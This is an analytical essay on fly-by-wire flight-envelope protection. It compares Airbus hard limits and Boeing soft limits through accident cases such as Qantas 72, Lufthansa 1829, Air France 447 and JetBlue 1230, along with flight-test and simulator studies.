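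The captain flew most of the descent at or slightly below the lowest speed that gives an appropriate margin above the stall. The airspeed scale showed this, but he was concentrating on the landing. The A320 also has a spoken low-speed warning, but ground-proximity alerts override it, and 15 of those alerts sounded below 300 feet. An Airbus simulation showed that the aircraft was in angle-of-attack protection from 150 feet down to the water.

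| Time | What the flight recorder shows |
|---|---|
| 15:30:36 | At about 100 feet, the captain begins pulling back progressively |
| 15:30:39 | At 50 feet, he pulls more abruptly |
| 15:30:41 | The stick reaches its rear stop |
| 15:30:43 | Touchdown at 125 knots, descending at 12.5 feet per second |

The captain was trying to flare, raising the nose to slow the descent just before touchdown. Although he had held the stick fully back for two seconds, the angle of attack at touchdown was between 13 and 14 degrees, about 3.5 degrees below the 17.5-degree maximum. According to the aircraft's performance study, quoted in the forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, the pitch rose from 9.5 to 11 degrees and then returned to 9.5.

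The study traces this to a term in the control law that damps the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly trades height for speed and back again. Damping is useful at altitude, but a contributor to the thread reasonably asked what purpose it served seconds before touchdown, when a phugoid had no time to develop.

The NTSB found that the protection let the captain pull fully back without risk of a stall. That was a considerable benefit for a pilot at low speed, with no engine power and no time to watch the airspeed. It also found that the software had weakened his nose-up commands, and warned that this could make it harder to flare. It still wrote that the aircraft "did provide maximum performance" for its weight and configuration. That is hard to reconcile with the unused 3.5 degrees, unless "maximum performance" means the most that the control law would allow at that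 moment.

FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a later account of the accident, states more strongly that the protection "inhibited the flare". It is uncertain how much softer the landing would have been without the protection. Airbus's target for a ditching was about 11 degrees of pitch and a flight path half a degree below horizontal. Flight 1549's path was 3.4 degrees below horizontal. In 12 simulated ditchings without engine power, pilots who knew what to expect managed a path shallower than 1.5 degrees only once, when an Airbus test pilot approached at high speed and levelled off just above the water. Flight 1549's low approach speed, which left little energy for the flare, probably mattered at least as much as the damping.

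Another part of the protection stopped the captain before he reached the hard limit. Airbus had not covered this effect in its training. The NTSB recommended that pilots learn about it in ground school but did not ask for a change to the control law.

### When 2.5 G is not enough

Rogers's objection to the G limit, that a pilot may be right to pull harder, also came up when the FAA approved the A350. The agency noted that some pilots were used to having extra capacity for an extreme emergency, such as recovering from an upset or avoiding a collision, but it found no regulatory or safety reason to prohibit the limiter.

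The objection is weaker at low speed. The greatest load a wing can produce before it stalls grows with the square of the airspeed, so an aircraft can pull 2.5 G only at about 1.6 times its level-flight stalling speed or faster. At 1.3 times that stalling speed, a typical margin for an approach, the wing stalls at about 1.7 G. The load limit then makes no difference, and pulling beyond the stalling angle would reduce the lift. An accurate angle-of-attack limit therefore restricts a slow aircraft little, apart from the small margin it keeps below maximum lift and side effects like those on flight 1549.

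At higher speeds, a pilot could use more than 2.5 G, and Airbus's reply depends on how quickly pilots pull back on the stick. Suppose one pilot reaches 2.5 G at once with full stick, while another, without a limiter, takes two seconds to build up to 3.5 G. Ignoring the loss of speed and treating the extra lift as purely vertical, the first aircraft climbs about 118 metres in four seconds and the second about 114. If the second pilot had taken the same two seconds to reach only 2.5 G, the aircraft would have climbed 69 metres. Over four seconds, the slower pull therefore loses about as much height as the extra 1 G gains, although the aircraft pulling 3.5 G would soon overtake the other.

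This supports Airbus if pilots without a limiter do hesitate. That seems likely, but neither Airbus nor the FAA backs it with measurements in these documents. The limiter does not help a pilot who pulls immediately and still needs more than 2.5 G. Airbus accepts that risk because it considers such cases much rarer than losses of control, as Lauber argued in his debate with Rogers.

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) for the A321neo XLR, a long-range member of the A320 family, require that protections not interfere with manoeuvres needed in normal and emergency operations. A manufacturer can demonstrate this for emergencies it has anticipated, but Rogers was worried about unanticipated ones.

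## When Airbus protections received false data

In normal law, an Airbus limits its pilots' commands using the angle of attack and airspeed values its computers accept as valid. On Qantas 72 in 2008 and Lufthansa 1829 in 2014, false angle of attack data made the computers push the nose down in ordinary flight. On XL Airways 888T in 2008 and Air France 447 in 2009, bad data left the aircraft without stall protection, and the crews stalled them and crashed. When an A320 pitched down by itself in October 2025, the fault was apparently in a flight control computer, not a sensor.

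### Qantas 72: a good vane and a bad air-data unit

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. At 04:40:26 UTC, one of its three air-data units began mixing false values with correct ones. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australian investigators at the ATSB, explains that the unit's processor had probably been attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. The flight control computers could therefore receive a different measurement labelled as angle of attack, even though the vane that measures that angle was working.

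The unit did not mark these air data as invalid, so the flight control computers had to detect the errors themselves. The autopilot disconnected, and stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly. The airspeed and altitude on the captain's display fluctuated, so he flew by the other pilot's display and the standby instruments. He saw no sign that the flight controls were at risk.

Two minutes after the fault began, the nose dropped. The captain pulled back at once, but for about 1.8 seconds his stick had no effect on the pitch. The aircraft reached 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 690 feet. The load fell to −0.8 G, which threw unbelted people against the ceiling. At 04:45:08 the nose dropped again, to 3.5 degrees below the horizon. This time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds, and the aircraft lost 400 feet.

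At least 110 passengers and 9 crew members were hurt. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 needed hospital treatment. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

### How two spikes passed the filter

For most measurements, the A330's computers used the middle of three values, so a single wild reading had no effect. Airbus treated the angle of attack differently because one of the vanes that measure it is on the left of the fuselage and the other two are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, the two right-hand vanes can share an error and make the left one look wrong. The computers therefore used the average of vane 1, on the left, and vane 2, on the right, and compared all three vanes to catch false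 readings.

A false reading from either vane would distort that average, so Airbus added a filter. If vane 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers ignored the current readings and used the last good angle for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, the computers rejected that vane's air-data unit for the rest of the flight. A brief spike would end before the computers returned to live readings, and if the error lasted, they would already have rejected the unit.

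But when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the next readings without applying the filter. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with two short spikes:

| Time since the first spike began | Angle from unit 1 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° (stored) |
| Before 1 s | Back to normal | 2.3° (stored) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° again | 26° (average of 50.6° and 2.3°) |
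| About 1.6 s | Back to normal | Falling gradually from 26° |

At 26 degrees, the computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall. The angle-of-attack protection moved the elevators 4 degrees, and a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6. To soften sudden errors, the filter also normally limited how fast the angle value could change. In this case the limit prolonged the error, because the value could return to normal only gradually after the spike ended.

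A larger error would have done less harm, because the computers would have switched to alternate law and dropped the angle-of-attack protection if the average of vanes 1 and 2 had exceeded 30 degrees. With vane 2 reading 2.3 degrees, vane 1 would have had to spike to about 58 degrees.

Airbus had introduced the flaw in 1991 or 1992, while redesigning the filter to fix a problem found in flight tests. Its safety assessment listed the hazard of a false high angle of attack causing a nose-down command, but nobody had considered that two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could trigger it. Testing was unlikely to reveal the flaw, because engineers mostly test for failures they have already imagined. The same air-data unit had failed in the same way in September 2006, when the crew received false warnings for about 30 minutes but the flight path was not affected.

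The ATSB classed the failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic, partly because it could not cause such a dive near the ground. Below 500 feet, the angle-of-attack protection acted only after two seconds of high readings, and the computers would reject the unit before a spike could last that long. The other function worked only above Mach 0.65 with the flaps and landing gear up. On the Qantas flight, the disturbances made the flight control computers detect faults in their own calculations, and the computers changed to alternate law after the second dive.

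This was the only such dive in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, a rate the ATSB considered within the limit of one in 10 million hours for a hazardous failure. A single event is weak evidence for that, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate extends to about one in 5 million hours, twice the limit.

The crew could have prevented the dives only by switching off the air-data part of the faulty unit. They received no message to do so, and the ATSB did not think most crews would have worked it out in two minutes. Airbus issued a procedure eight days after the accident. When the same failure occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus later removed the 1.2-second memory and added a check that rejects a unit whose angle-of-attack readings keep jumping.

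### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen vanes against one

On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, was climbing away from Bilbao when two of its angle-of-attack vanes, numbers 1 and 2, froze. According to the German accident investigator (BFU, 2015), they stuck at about 4.5 degrees roughly eight minutes after take-off. They had worked normally until then, so the reading looked plausible. The third vane kept moving, but the computers used it only to check the other two, and at first its reading did not differ enough for them to reject any of the three.

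The frozen reading became a problem as the aircraft sped up. Alpha prot, the angle at which the protection starts, falls as the Mach number rises. At Mach 0.675 it was 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading. The autopilot would have stayed on until the reading was one degree above alpha prot, but the co-pilot disconnected it after noticing something odd on the airspeed scale. The protection activated immediately and lowered the nose.

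As with MCAS, lowering the nose did not reduce the false reading, so the correction continued. The dive also increased the Mach number, which lowered alpha prot further. The co-pilot pulled the stick as much as three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft still went from 4.5 degrees nose-up to 3.5 degrees nose-down and descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute.

After about 45 seconds, the commander took over and pulled the stick fully back, which stopped the descent at about 27,000 feet, after a loss of roughly 4,000 feet. During the recovery, the computers rejected the air-data unit connected to the only working vane, because its reading differed from the other two. The commander then had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. He could not trim the force away, because the protection does not allow more nose-up trim than was set when it activated.

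Pulling the stick fully back commands alpha max, and the nose rises only if alpha max is greater than the measured angle. The pull worked because alpha max was 5.8 degrees when the autopilot disconnected, above the frozen reading of 4.5. But alpha max falls as the Mach number rises. If it drops below the frozen reading, the nose keeps going down even with the stick fully back. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) warned that in the worst case full back stick could not stop the dive, and that the crew could lose control.

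The crew found no checklist that fit their situation and exchanged text messages with the airline's engineers. A fault message pointed to vane 3, the one that was working, so the engineers suggested switching off its air-data unit if necessary. That changed nothing, because the flight control computers had already rejected that unit. The engineers then realised that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen. At 08:59, after the commander had been pulling for 54 minutes, the crew switched off unit 2. The flight control computers changed to alternate law, the protection stopped, and the commander no longer had to pull. The autopilot and automatic trim worked again, and the aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later.

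A directive from the U.S. Department of Transportation describes an earlier case on another Airbus, in which all the vanes became blocked during a climb and set off the protection as the Mach number increased. The directive gave crews an emergency procedure but let airlines remove it from the manual once they had replaced the plates fitted with the sensors. That may be why the Lufthansa crew found no procedure. Replacing the plates dealt with one cause of blocked vanes, but vanes blocked for any reason could still put the aircraft into a dive.

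In December 2014, Airbus issued a new procedure for switching off two of the three air-data units, and EASA made it mandatory. In May 2015, EASA also ordered airlines to replace certain older types of captain's and first officer's vanes with a model designed to work better in heavy rain. Airlines had 7 months to do this on the A318 and A321, and 22 months on the A319 and A320. The new vanes made it less likely that two would freeze at the same time, but if they did, the crew would still have to recognise the problem and switch off two air-data units.

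### XL Airways 888T: the same fault at low speed

Two frozen vanes had the opposite effect on the A320 test flight mentioned earlier. On 27 November 2008, two pilots from XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan, in southern France, to check the aircraft's systems before its planned return to its owner, Air New Zealand. According to BEA, a pilot and three engineers from Air New Zealand were also aboard, along with an engineer from New Zealand's aviation authority.

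Three days earlier, water had got into two of the angle-of-attack sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the water froze shortly after the aircraft reached 32,000 feet. Albright (2016) notes that the two sensors' vanes stayed at almost identical angles for the rest of the flight.

One of the checks was to slow the aircraft until the angle-of-attack protection activated. An air traffic controller had refused the crew's request to do manoeuvres, which disrupted their programme, and they improvised this check at low altitude. They kept slowing down as they waited for the protection, which the frozen vanes had disabled. The aircraft stalled, the crew did not recover, and all seven people on board died.

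The protection acted wrongly on the Lufthansa flight but failed to act on the XL Airways flight because the two aircraft were flying at different speeds. At high Mach numbers, alpha prot falls to the few degrees at which an aircraft normally cruises. At low speed it is much higher, so the XL Airways aircraft could approach a stall while two of its vanes remained frozen at an earlier angle.

The crew had reason to trust the protection, which works on almost every flight, but they were there to check whether it worked on this aircraft. The check would have been much safer at high altitude, with a minimum speed at which the crew would abandon it and accelerate.

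### Air France 447: the protection withdrawn

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight control system rejected the air data, disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle, and switched to a control law with fewer protections. The Flight Safety Foundation describes the system as "reacting as designed". Unlike the computers on the Qantas and Lufthansa flights, Flight 447's computers detected that their data were unreliable and stopped enforcing the limit.

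The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. One said they had lost the speeds, then said "alternate law protections", so he had noticed the change. But the nose rose past 10 degrees. Investigators found that "inappropriate control inputs" destabilised the flight path, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

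SKYbrary's *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009* says that all three airspeed displays returned to normal after short intervals. By then the pilots had a more serious problem, which correct speeds did not solve.

Eight months before Air France 447, the Qantas crew had also heard stall warnings in an A330, but those were false and the crew were right to ignore them. The captain could check his display against two others that agreed. On Air France 447 the warning was real, but the pilots had just seen their instruments give false information. The aircraft also did not display the angle of attack, which would have shown them directly that they were stalling. When the air data are bad, pilots cannot simply always believe or always doubt the stall warning.

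If the computers had kept the protection, it would have acted late or not at all. The stall warning depends on the angle of attack, so the aircraft probably still had a usable measurement of it. But alpha prot varies with Mach number, which the computers calculate using the pitot probes, and a falsely low speed would have set alpha prot too high. Dropping the protection was therefore reasonable given how Airbus had designed the limit, though a simpler limit that did not need airspeed might have helped this crew.

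Returning control to the pilots had usually worked. Ice had affected airspeed readings on other A330s, and the ATSB states that the type had no fatal accidents until 2009. The regulator and manufacturer knew about the icing problem. AVweb reports that EASA had confirmed how serious this failure was but had not required new probes, and that work to replace the old ones began two days before the crash. As with MCAS, safety depended on how reliably an ordinary crew would respond to a sudden and confusing failure.

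### JetBlue 1230: a fault in the computer itself

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot, which had stayed on, corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The crew diverted to Tampa.

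The suspected cause was one of the A320's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands from the pilot or autopilot into movements of those surfaces. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes JetBlue's report to the FAA, which identified ELAC 2 as the source and said mechanics had replaced it. BEA says the pitch-down probably happened while one ELAC was taking over from the other. None of these accounts mentions a false sensor reading or says the angle-of-attack protection had activated.

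Airbus said intense solar radiation might have caused the malfunction, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. High-energy particles can change data stored in a computer chip. Passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computer, dispute this explanation. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that their lawyers point to BEA's notice, which mentions the switchover but not radiation.

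The two explanations are compatible, because radiation could have caused the fault that led one computer to take over from the other. BEA's notice also only summarized preliminary information from the American authorities. But the evidence for radiation is thin. In its account, the NTSB names a concern about the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor, does not mention radiation, and describes the investigation as continuing. EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026), a later directive, still lists the ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor.

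On 28 November 2025, before the cause was firmly established, EASA and the FAA (2026) issued emergency directives requiring airlines to replace or modify the affected computers. EASA warned that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. About 6,000 aircraft needed the work by 30 November, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). On newer aircraft, mechanics could return the computer to an earlier software version in a few hours at most, but some older ones needed new hardware. The earlier version solved the problem, which suggests the newer software was more vulnerable, whatever had corrupted or disrupted it.

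The JetBlue pitch-down lasted about five seconds, so a checklist like the one regulators relied on after Lion Air 610 would have done little against the A320 fault. The fault was also much easier to fix than the flaws in MCAS, because most aircraft only had to return to their previous software.

The JetBlue case also needs a different safeguard from the others. On Qantas 72, the false data came from outside the flight control computers, so a better filter could reject them. If data are corrupted inside the computer that moves the elevators, comparing three vanes does not help, because all three can be correct. Another computer has to check the commands, as the second flight control computer now does on the MAX. The ATSB could not determine whether a particle strike had also triggered the Qantas failure, but in 2011 it warned that such strikes remained a risk and that no specific certification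 requirement covered them.

### The four sensor-data cases and MCAS

The JetBlue fault does not appear to have involved a flight limit, so the table compares MCAS only with the four earlier Airbus cases.

| Case | Faults needed | Did the crew know about the function? | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS accidents | One false sensor | Not on Lion Air 610. Ethiopian 302's crew had a bulletin that described its effects | Trim fully nose-up, then use the cutout switches |
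| Qantas 72 | One air-data unit, with spikes 1.2 seconds apart | Yes, but not that this fault could set it off | Each command soon ended. Switching off the unit's air data would have prevented more |
| Lufthansa 1829 | Two vanes frozen at similar angles | Yes, but they had no checklist for the fault | Pull hard, then switch off an air-data unit |
| XL Airways 888T | Two vanes frozen by water from the same rinse | Yes, they were testing it | Stop slowing down before the stall |
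| Air France 447 | Airspeed probes blocked by the same icing | Yes, one pilot mentioned the change of law | Lower the nose |

Qantas 72 showed that a single fault could cause a dive despite the Airbus design's three sensors. But the fault had to produce spikes with particular timing, and this caused one dive in 28 million flight hours. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours when Lion Air 610 crashed. The comparison rests on very few events, but a second MAX crashed less than five months later, so the difference is unlikely to be just chance. In each of the other three Airbus cases, a single cause had probably disabled several sensors.

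Having a procedure for the specific fault helped crews more than knowing about the protection. The XL Airways crew knew about the protection and relied on it too much. The Lufthansa crew also knew about it but needed almost an hour and help from the ground to turn it off. The second Qantas crew had a procedure for their fault and acted within 28 seconds. The Ethiopian crew also had a procedure and acted in about 38 seconds, but they still lost the aircraft.

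That was because switching off the air-data unit stopped the nose-down command on the Lufthansa flight and let the automatic trim work again, while the Ethiopian crew's switches stopped MCAS but left the aircraft badly out of trim. The Qantas crew had even less to correct after the dives, because the protection had used the elevators, which returned to normal once the false command ended.

Altitude also helped the Airbus crews. Both false activations happened above 30,000 feet and nobody died, whereas 235 people died on the two flights without working protection. The height was only partly luck, because vanes frozen at a normal climbing or cruising angle set off the protection only at high Mach numbers, which airliners usually reach well above the ground. MCAS could act soon after take-off, and the Ethiopian crew were only about 1,500 feet above the airfield when they used the cutout switches.

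## Boeing soft limits and how the two designs compare

When a pilot pulls a Boeing 777 towards a stall, the control column becomes harder to pull, but the computers never block the pilot's input. Boeing introduced these soft limits with the 777 in 1995 and kept them on the 787. In *Boeing B-777* (2001), the Boeing engineer Gregg Bartley distinguishes envelope protection, which deters a pilot from crossing a limit, from envelope limiting, which makes crossing it impossible. On the 777, Bartley writes, "none of these features limit the action of the pilot". American flight rules make the pilot in command the final authority on the operation of the aircraft, and soft limits apply the same principle to the controls.

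### What a pull on the column asks for

The 777's column works like an older Boeing's as far as the pilot can tell, but it does not directly set the elevator's position. As on an Airbus, a pull commands a manoeuvre, and the computers work out how far to move the elevator. Boeing starts from the same quantity, C*, which combines load and pitch rate, and subtracts a term for airspeed. Niedermeier and Lambregts give the result as:

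C*U = C* − K × (V − V_ref)

Here V is the airspeed, V_ref is the speed the pilot has trimmed for, and K is a constant. When the pilot releases the column, the computers drive C*U towards zero. If the aircraft is flying faster than V_ref, C* must be positive, so the nose rises and the aircraft slows. If it is flying too slowly, the nose drops. K must be small, because a large value would quickly undo any climb or descent the pilot had just set up.

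The speed term restores the natural safeguard that Airbus's version of C* removes. A 777 pilot has to keep pulling to fly slower than the trimmed speed, so the force on the column reflects speed throughout the flight.

In normal flight, the 777's thumb switches change V_ref rather than moving the stabilizer directly. The computers use the elevator to reach the new speed, then move the stabilizer until the elevator returns to neutral. Computers therefore do more of the trimming on a 777 than on a 737.

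### Where the controls push back

The 787 has the same kinds of protection. This table combines Bartley's description of the 777 with details of the 787 from SmartCockpit, a pilot-training site.

| Protection | Threshold | What the pilot feels | How the pilot goes further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | About the minimum manoeuvring speed at lower altitudes | Nose-up trim stops working, and flying slower takes a steady, heavier pull | Keep pulling |
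| Overspeed | Maximum operating speed | Nose-down trim stops working, and flying faster takes twice the normal push | Keep pushing |
| Bank | A preset bank angle | The wheel turns back, to return the aircraft to within 30 degrees of bank | Turn the wheel harder |

A 777 pilot can slow down by trimming nose-up a little at a time. Each press of the trim switch lowers V_ref until it reaches the minimum manoeuvring speed, which is the top of an amber band on the airspeed scale. Further presses have no effect. To fly slower, the pilot has to hold the column back and cannot trim the force away. Closer to the stall, the force increases more steeply, and the computers stop moving the stabilizer automatically. If the pilot keeps pulling, the aircraft stalls.

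An Airbus pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets the maximum permitted angle of attack, whereas a 777 pilot who does the same may stall. The soft limit therefore works only if the pilot responds to the force. When escaping from terrain, the pilot must also know where to stop. To help with this, the 777 has a pitch limit indicator, a mark on the display that shows how far the nose can rise before the stick shaker starts.

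The 777 gives less warning of excessive load. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a report for the American pilots' union, notes that the column grows heavier as the pilot pulls harder, but the pilot gets no other sign that the aircraft has reached 2.5 G. A pilot concentrating on avoiding a mountain could exceed the design load without knowing it.

### MCAS by Boeing's own standard

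MCAS's most serious departure from the soft-limit principle was that pilots could not override it by pulling harder. A harder pull overcomes the stall protection on the 777, but on the MAX it raised the elevator while MCAS could keep moving the stabilizer, which reduced the elevator's effect.

Boeing kept the older safeguard on the 787. SmartCockpit describes a column cutout that disables a trim switch when either pilot holds the column against the trim that switch is commanding. The cutout is meant for a jammed or failed switch, but it applies the same rule that pulling back stops nose-down trim, which Boeing bypassed for MCAS.

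Pilots could also learn less from the column force on the MAX. When a 777's column gets heavy at low speed, the airspeed scale shows why, and the extra force goes away if the pilot speeds up. MCAS made the column heavy by putting the aircraft out of trim, which feels much the same whatever has moved the stabilizer, so pilots could not tell from the force that an angle-of-attack sensor was the source. If they eased their pull, the nose dropped.

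Pilots of the 777 could read about its protections in a flight manual, but Boeing had removed MCAS from the MAX manuals. Niedermeier and Lambregts take their description of all three 777 protections from a Continental Airlines flight manual.

The designs also differ in what pilots can still do after switching the automation off. A guarded switch on the 777's overhead panel disconnects the main flight computers and puts the aircraft in direct mode, in which simpler electronics connect the pilot's controls to the surfaces. Pilots lose the protections but can still use the thumb switches to trim the aircraft by moving the stabilizer. On the 787, pilots who shut down the stabilizer in normal mode can still trim with the elevators. On the MAX, pilots who used the cutout switches could trim only with the hand wheel.

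Even Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft do not always give the pilot a force cue. If the 787's computers calculate that the tail is about to hit the runway, they reduce the elevator's movement without any feedback through the column. The missing cue is easier to accept here because the pilot's natural response, continuing to pull, overrides the function.

### Both makers automate, and both systems degrade

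At the edge of the flight envelope, when everything works, it is roughly right to say that Airbus's system overrides the pilot and Boeing's does not. Elsewhere this common summary is misleading, because both makers' computers interpret the pilot's commands and trim the stabilizer. The 777 also applies rudder by itself when the thrust of its two engines differs by more than about 10 per cent.

The 777 even has a hard limit on engine thrust. Rogers explains that airlines could order one of its engine models with different maximum ratings, and the engine's software enforced the chosen rating. On an aircraft with the lower rating, the pilot could not get the extra thrust even in an emergency. In simulated wind shear after take-off, a 777 with 74,000 pounds of thrust per engine lost 380 feet on average, compared with 200 feet at 90,000 pounds. The McDonnell Douglas MD-90 had a soft limit, so its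 pilots could push the throttles through a bar to get emergency thrust.

Like Airbus's computers, Boeing's fall back to simpler modes when they lose equipment or data.

| Boeing mode | Who computes the commands | Envelope protection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Main flight computers | Stall, overspeed and bank |
| Secondary | Main flight computers, with fewer functions | None |
| Direct | Simpler electronics that bypass the main computers | None |

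The 777 has three main flight computers, each with three channels that check one another. For measurements that must stay available after one failure, the computers use at least three inputs and take the middle value. If one input has already failed and the other two disagree, the computers discard both because there is no way to determine which is correct. The redesigned MCAS shuts down for the same reason. A total loss of air data puts the 777 in secondary mode, which has no stall protection. Soft limits would not have kept that protection working for a crew without air data, and pilots who had learned to rely on a heavy column would have to notice that the heaviness was missing.

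False data can also get past the checks. In 2005, a 777 climbing through 38,000 feet near Perth, Australia, pitched up to almost 20 degrees. Niedermeier and Lambregts trace this to a fault in the software that managed the aircraft's accelerometers, which measure the load that C*U uses. When a backup accelerometer failed, the software brought back one that had failed earlier, and the flight computers acted on its readings.

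The control law uses the measurement that was false throughout the flight, not just near a limit. Making a limit soft does not protect a pilot from bad data in the rest of the control law. Boeing's fly-by-wire design gives pilots more authority at the limits than Airbus's does, but both designs depend on sensors almost everywhere.

### An A330 and a 777 escape from imaginary terrain

The most direct comparison of the two designs comes from flight tests that Rogers's committee ran with an Airbus A330-200 in Toulouse and a Boeing 777-300 in Seattle. The pilots flew the manoeuvre used to escape terrain after a ground-proximity warning.

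Boeing's procedure was to apply maximum thrust and raise the nose to 20 degrees, with the stick shaker or the start of buffeting as the upper limit. Airbus's procedure was to apply full thrust and pull the stick all the way back. The committee also tried pulling up at 3 degrees per second, the gentler rate that pilots of conventional aircraft use. At that rate, the nose takes almost six seconds to rise from level to 17.5 degrees.

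Neither design had a distinct advantage when the pilots made a set control input without adjusting it, but when they adjusted their inputs to reach a target, they got there faster and more consistently in the A330. The 777 could pitch up faster and pull more G, which shortened the time spent below the starting altitude but did not necessarily reduce the height lost.

In both aircraft, pulling quickly generally worked better than pulling at 3 degrees per second. This partly supports Airbus's argument that a pilot gains more from being able to pull at once than from access to extra G. But the 777's pilots could also pull abruptly without fear of stalling or overloading the aircraft, according to Rogers, so hard limits were not the only way to get this benefit.

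A pilot also has to trust the limit enough to use it. Rogers found that no American operator followed Airbus's full-stick procedure, because none thought it prudent. Their pilots flew aircraft with hard limits but used a technique designed for aircraft without them.

Although the A330 produced more consistent results, the evaluators preferred the 777's soft limits. Rogers acknowledges that this was a subjective judgement, based on the concern that situations might arise that the designers had not foreseen. Since the pilots' union had an interest in pilot authority, its findings in the A330's favour are more persuasive than its overall preference.

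The tests still do not isolate the effect of hard limits. The aircraft also differed in size, engines, displays and controls, and the evaluators knew they were about to perform an escape. Lauber said in Aviation Today that only about 100 feet separates survival from death in most collisions with terrain. A small advantage could therefore matter, but with this many differences between the aircraft, it cannot be reliably attributed to any one of them.

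Simulator studies of the control laws underlying the limits are also inconclusive. Niedermeier and Lambregts describe one study in which pilots controlled airspeed less well without a speed term like Boeing's, and another in which removing the term reduced pilots' workload during the approach. Many pilots in the second study liked not having to trim, but some felt that trimming kept them involved. These results concern ordinary flying, so they do not show which kind of limit is safer.

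### A hard limit with an override

Rogers wanted to combine the designs so that a pilot would normally get the consistent performance of a hard limit, but could override it if that performance was not enough. He pointed to the F-16 fighter, whose original hard limits did not leave pilots enough control to recover from a type of stall that the plane's designers had not predicted. The manufacturer later added a manual override.

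How much an airliner would gain from extra G depends on the manoeuvre. For an aircraft pulling out of a dive at constant speed and constant load, the height it needs is:

h = (V² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

Here n is the load in G, γ is the initial dive angle, V is the true airspeed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. From a 30-degree dive at 300 knots, the aircraft needs about 208 metres of height to level out at 2.5 G, 157 at 3 G and 127 at 3.5 G. The first press of Rogers's half-G button would save about 50 metres, and the second would save another 30.

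These savings assume that the pilot presses the button immediately. At 300 knots in a 30-degree dive, an aircraft loses about 77 metres of altitude every second, so a one-second delay would cancel nearly all the benefit of both presses. An override could still save a pilot who was already at the limit and could see that staying within it would not be enough.

Rogers also proposed a limit that varied with weight. An A320 at its take-off weight of 169,750 pounds can pull 2.5 G. At 130,000 pounds, the same total lift would produce about 3.3 G. But an engine weighs the same whether the fuel tanks are full or empty, so the load on its mounts still increases with G. Rogers reports that Airbus had no engineering analysis to support the higher structural limits this implies. A variable limit is worth researching, but the wing's spare strength alone does not show that it would be safe.

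Any override also has to work when the sensors fail. A button that releases half a G would not have helped the Lufthansa crew whose frozen vanes made the computers lower the nose, because the computers were enforcing a limit on angle of attack. The crew needed a quick way to turn that protection off completely. The 777's disconnect switch does this, although the crew still has to realise that the protection is wrong.

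### Putting the force back into a sidestick

An Airbus sidestick has a spring, but its feel does not change near a limit. Rogers cites unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, a flight-research company, suggesting that increasing force works poorly as a soft limit on a controller with travel as short as a sidestick's. He thought Airbus might have had to use hard limits once it had chosen sidesticks.

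Without a cue, pilots may be slow to respond when a protection activates. In 2000, turbulence over the North Atlantic activated the angle-of-attack protection on an Airbus A340. Niedermeier and Lambregts report that no sound or message alerted the crew, who made no stick input for 18 seconds. The aircraft climbed from 36,000 to 38,400 feet and came dangerously close to an A330 at 37,000 feet. A slight push on the stick would have ended the protection.

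Motors are now small and reliable enough to apply forces to a sidestick. Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues (2021), in *Flying by Feeling*, tested three ways of using them in simulators of an A320-like aircraft. Pilots had to recover from wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, while flying close to the limits. One experiment also included an approach with ice on the wings.

| Cue in the stick | Pilots | Main result |
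|---|---|---|
| A pulse, a stick shaker, extra stiffness and a shifting neutral position | 11 Airbus pilots, each with and without the cues | No significant change in performance, safety margins or workload |
| Sawtooth vibrations that indicate which way to correct | 24 pilots with private or light-aircraft licences, each with and without the cues | Average height loss of 286 metres with the cues and 294 without, not a significant difference |
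| Extra stiffness, plus movement of the stick towards the correction | 12 pilots with the cues, compared with separate groups | Better safety on the first run, but worse performance once the cues stopped |

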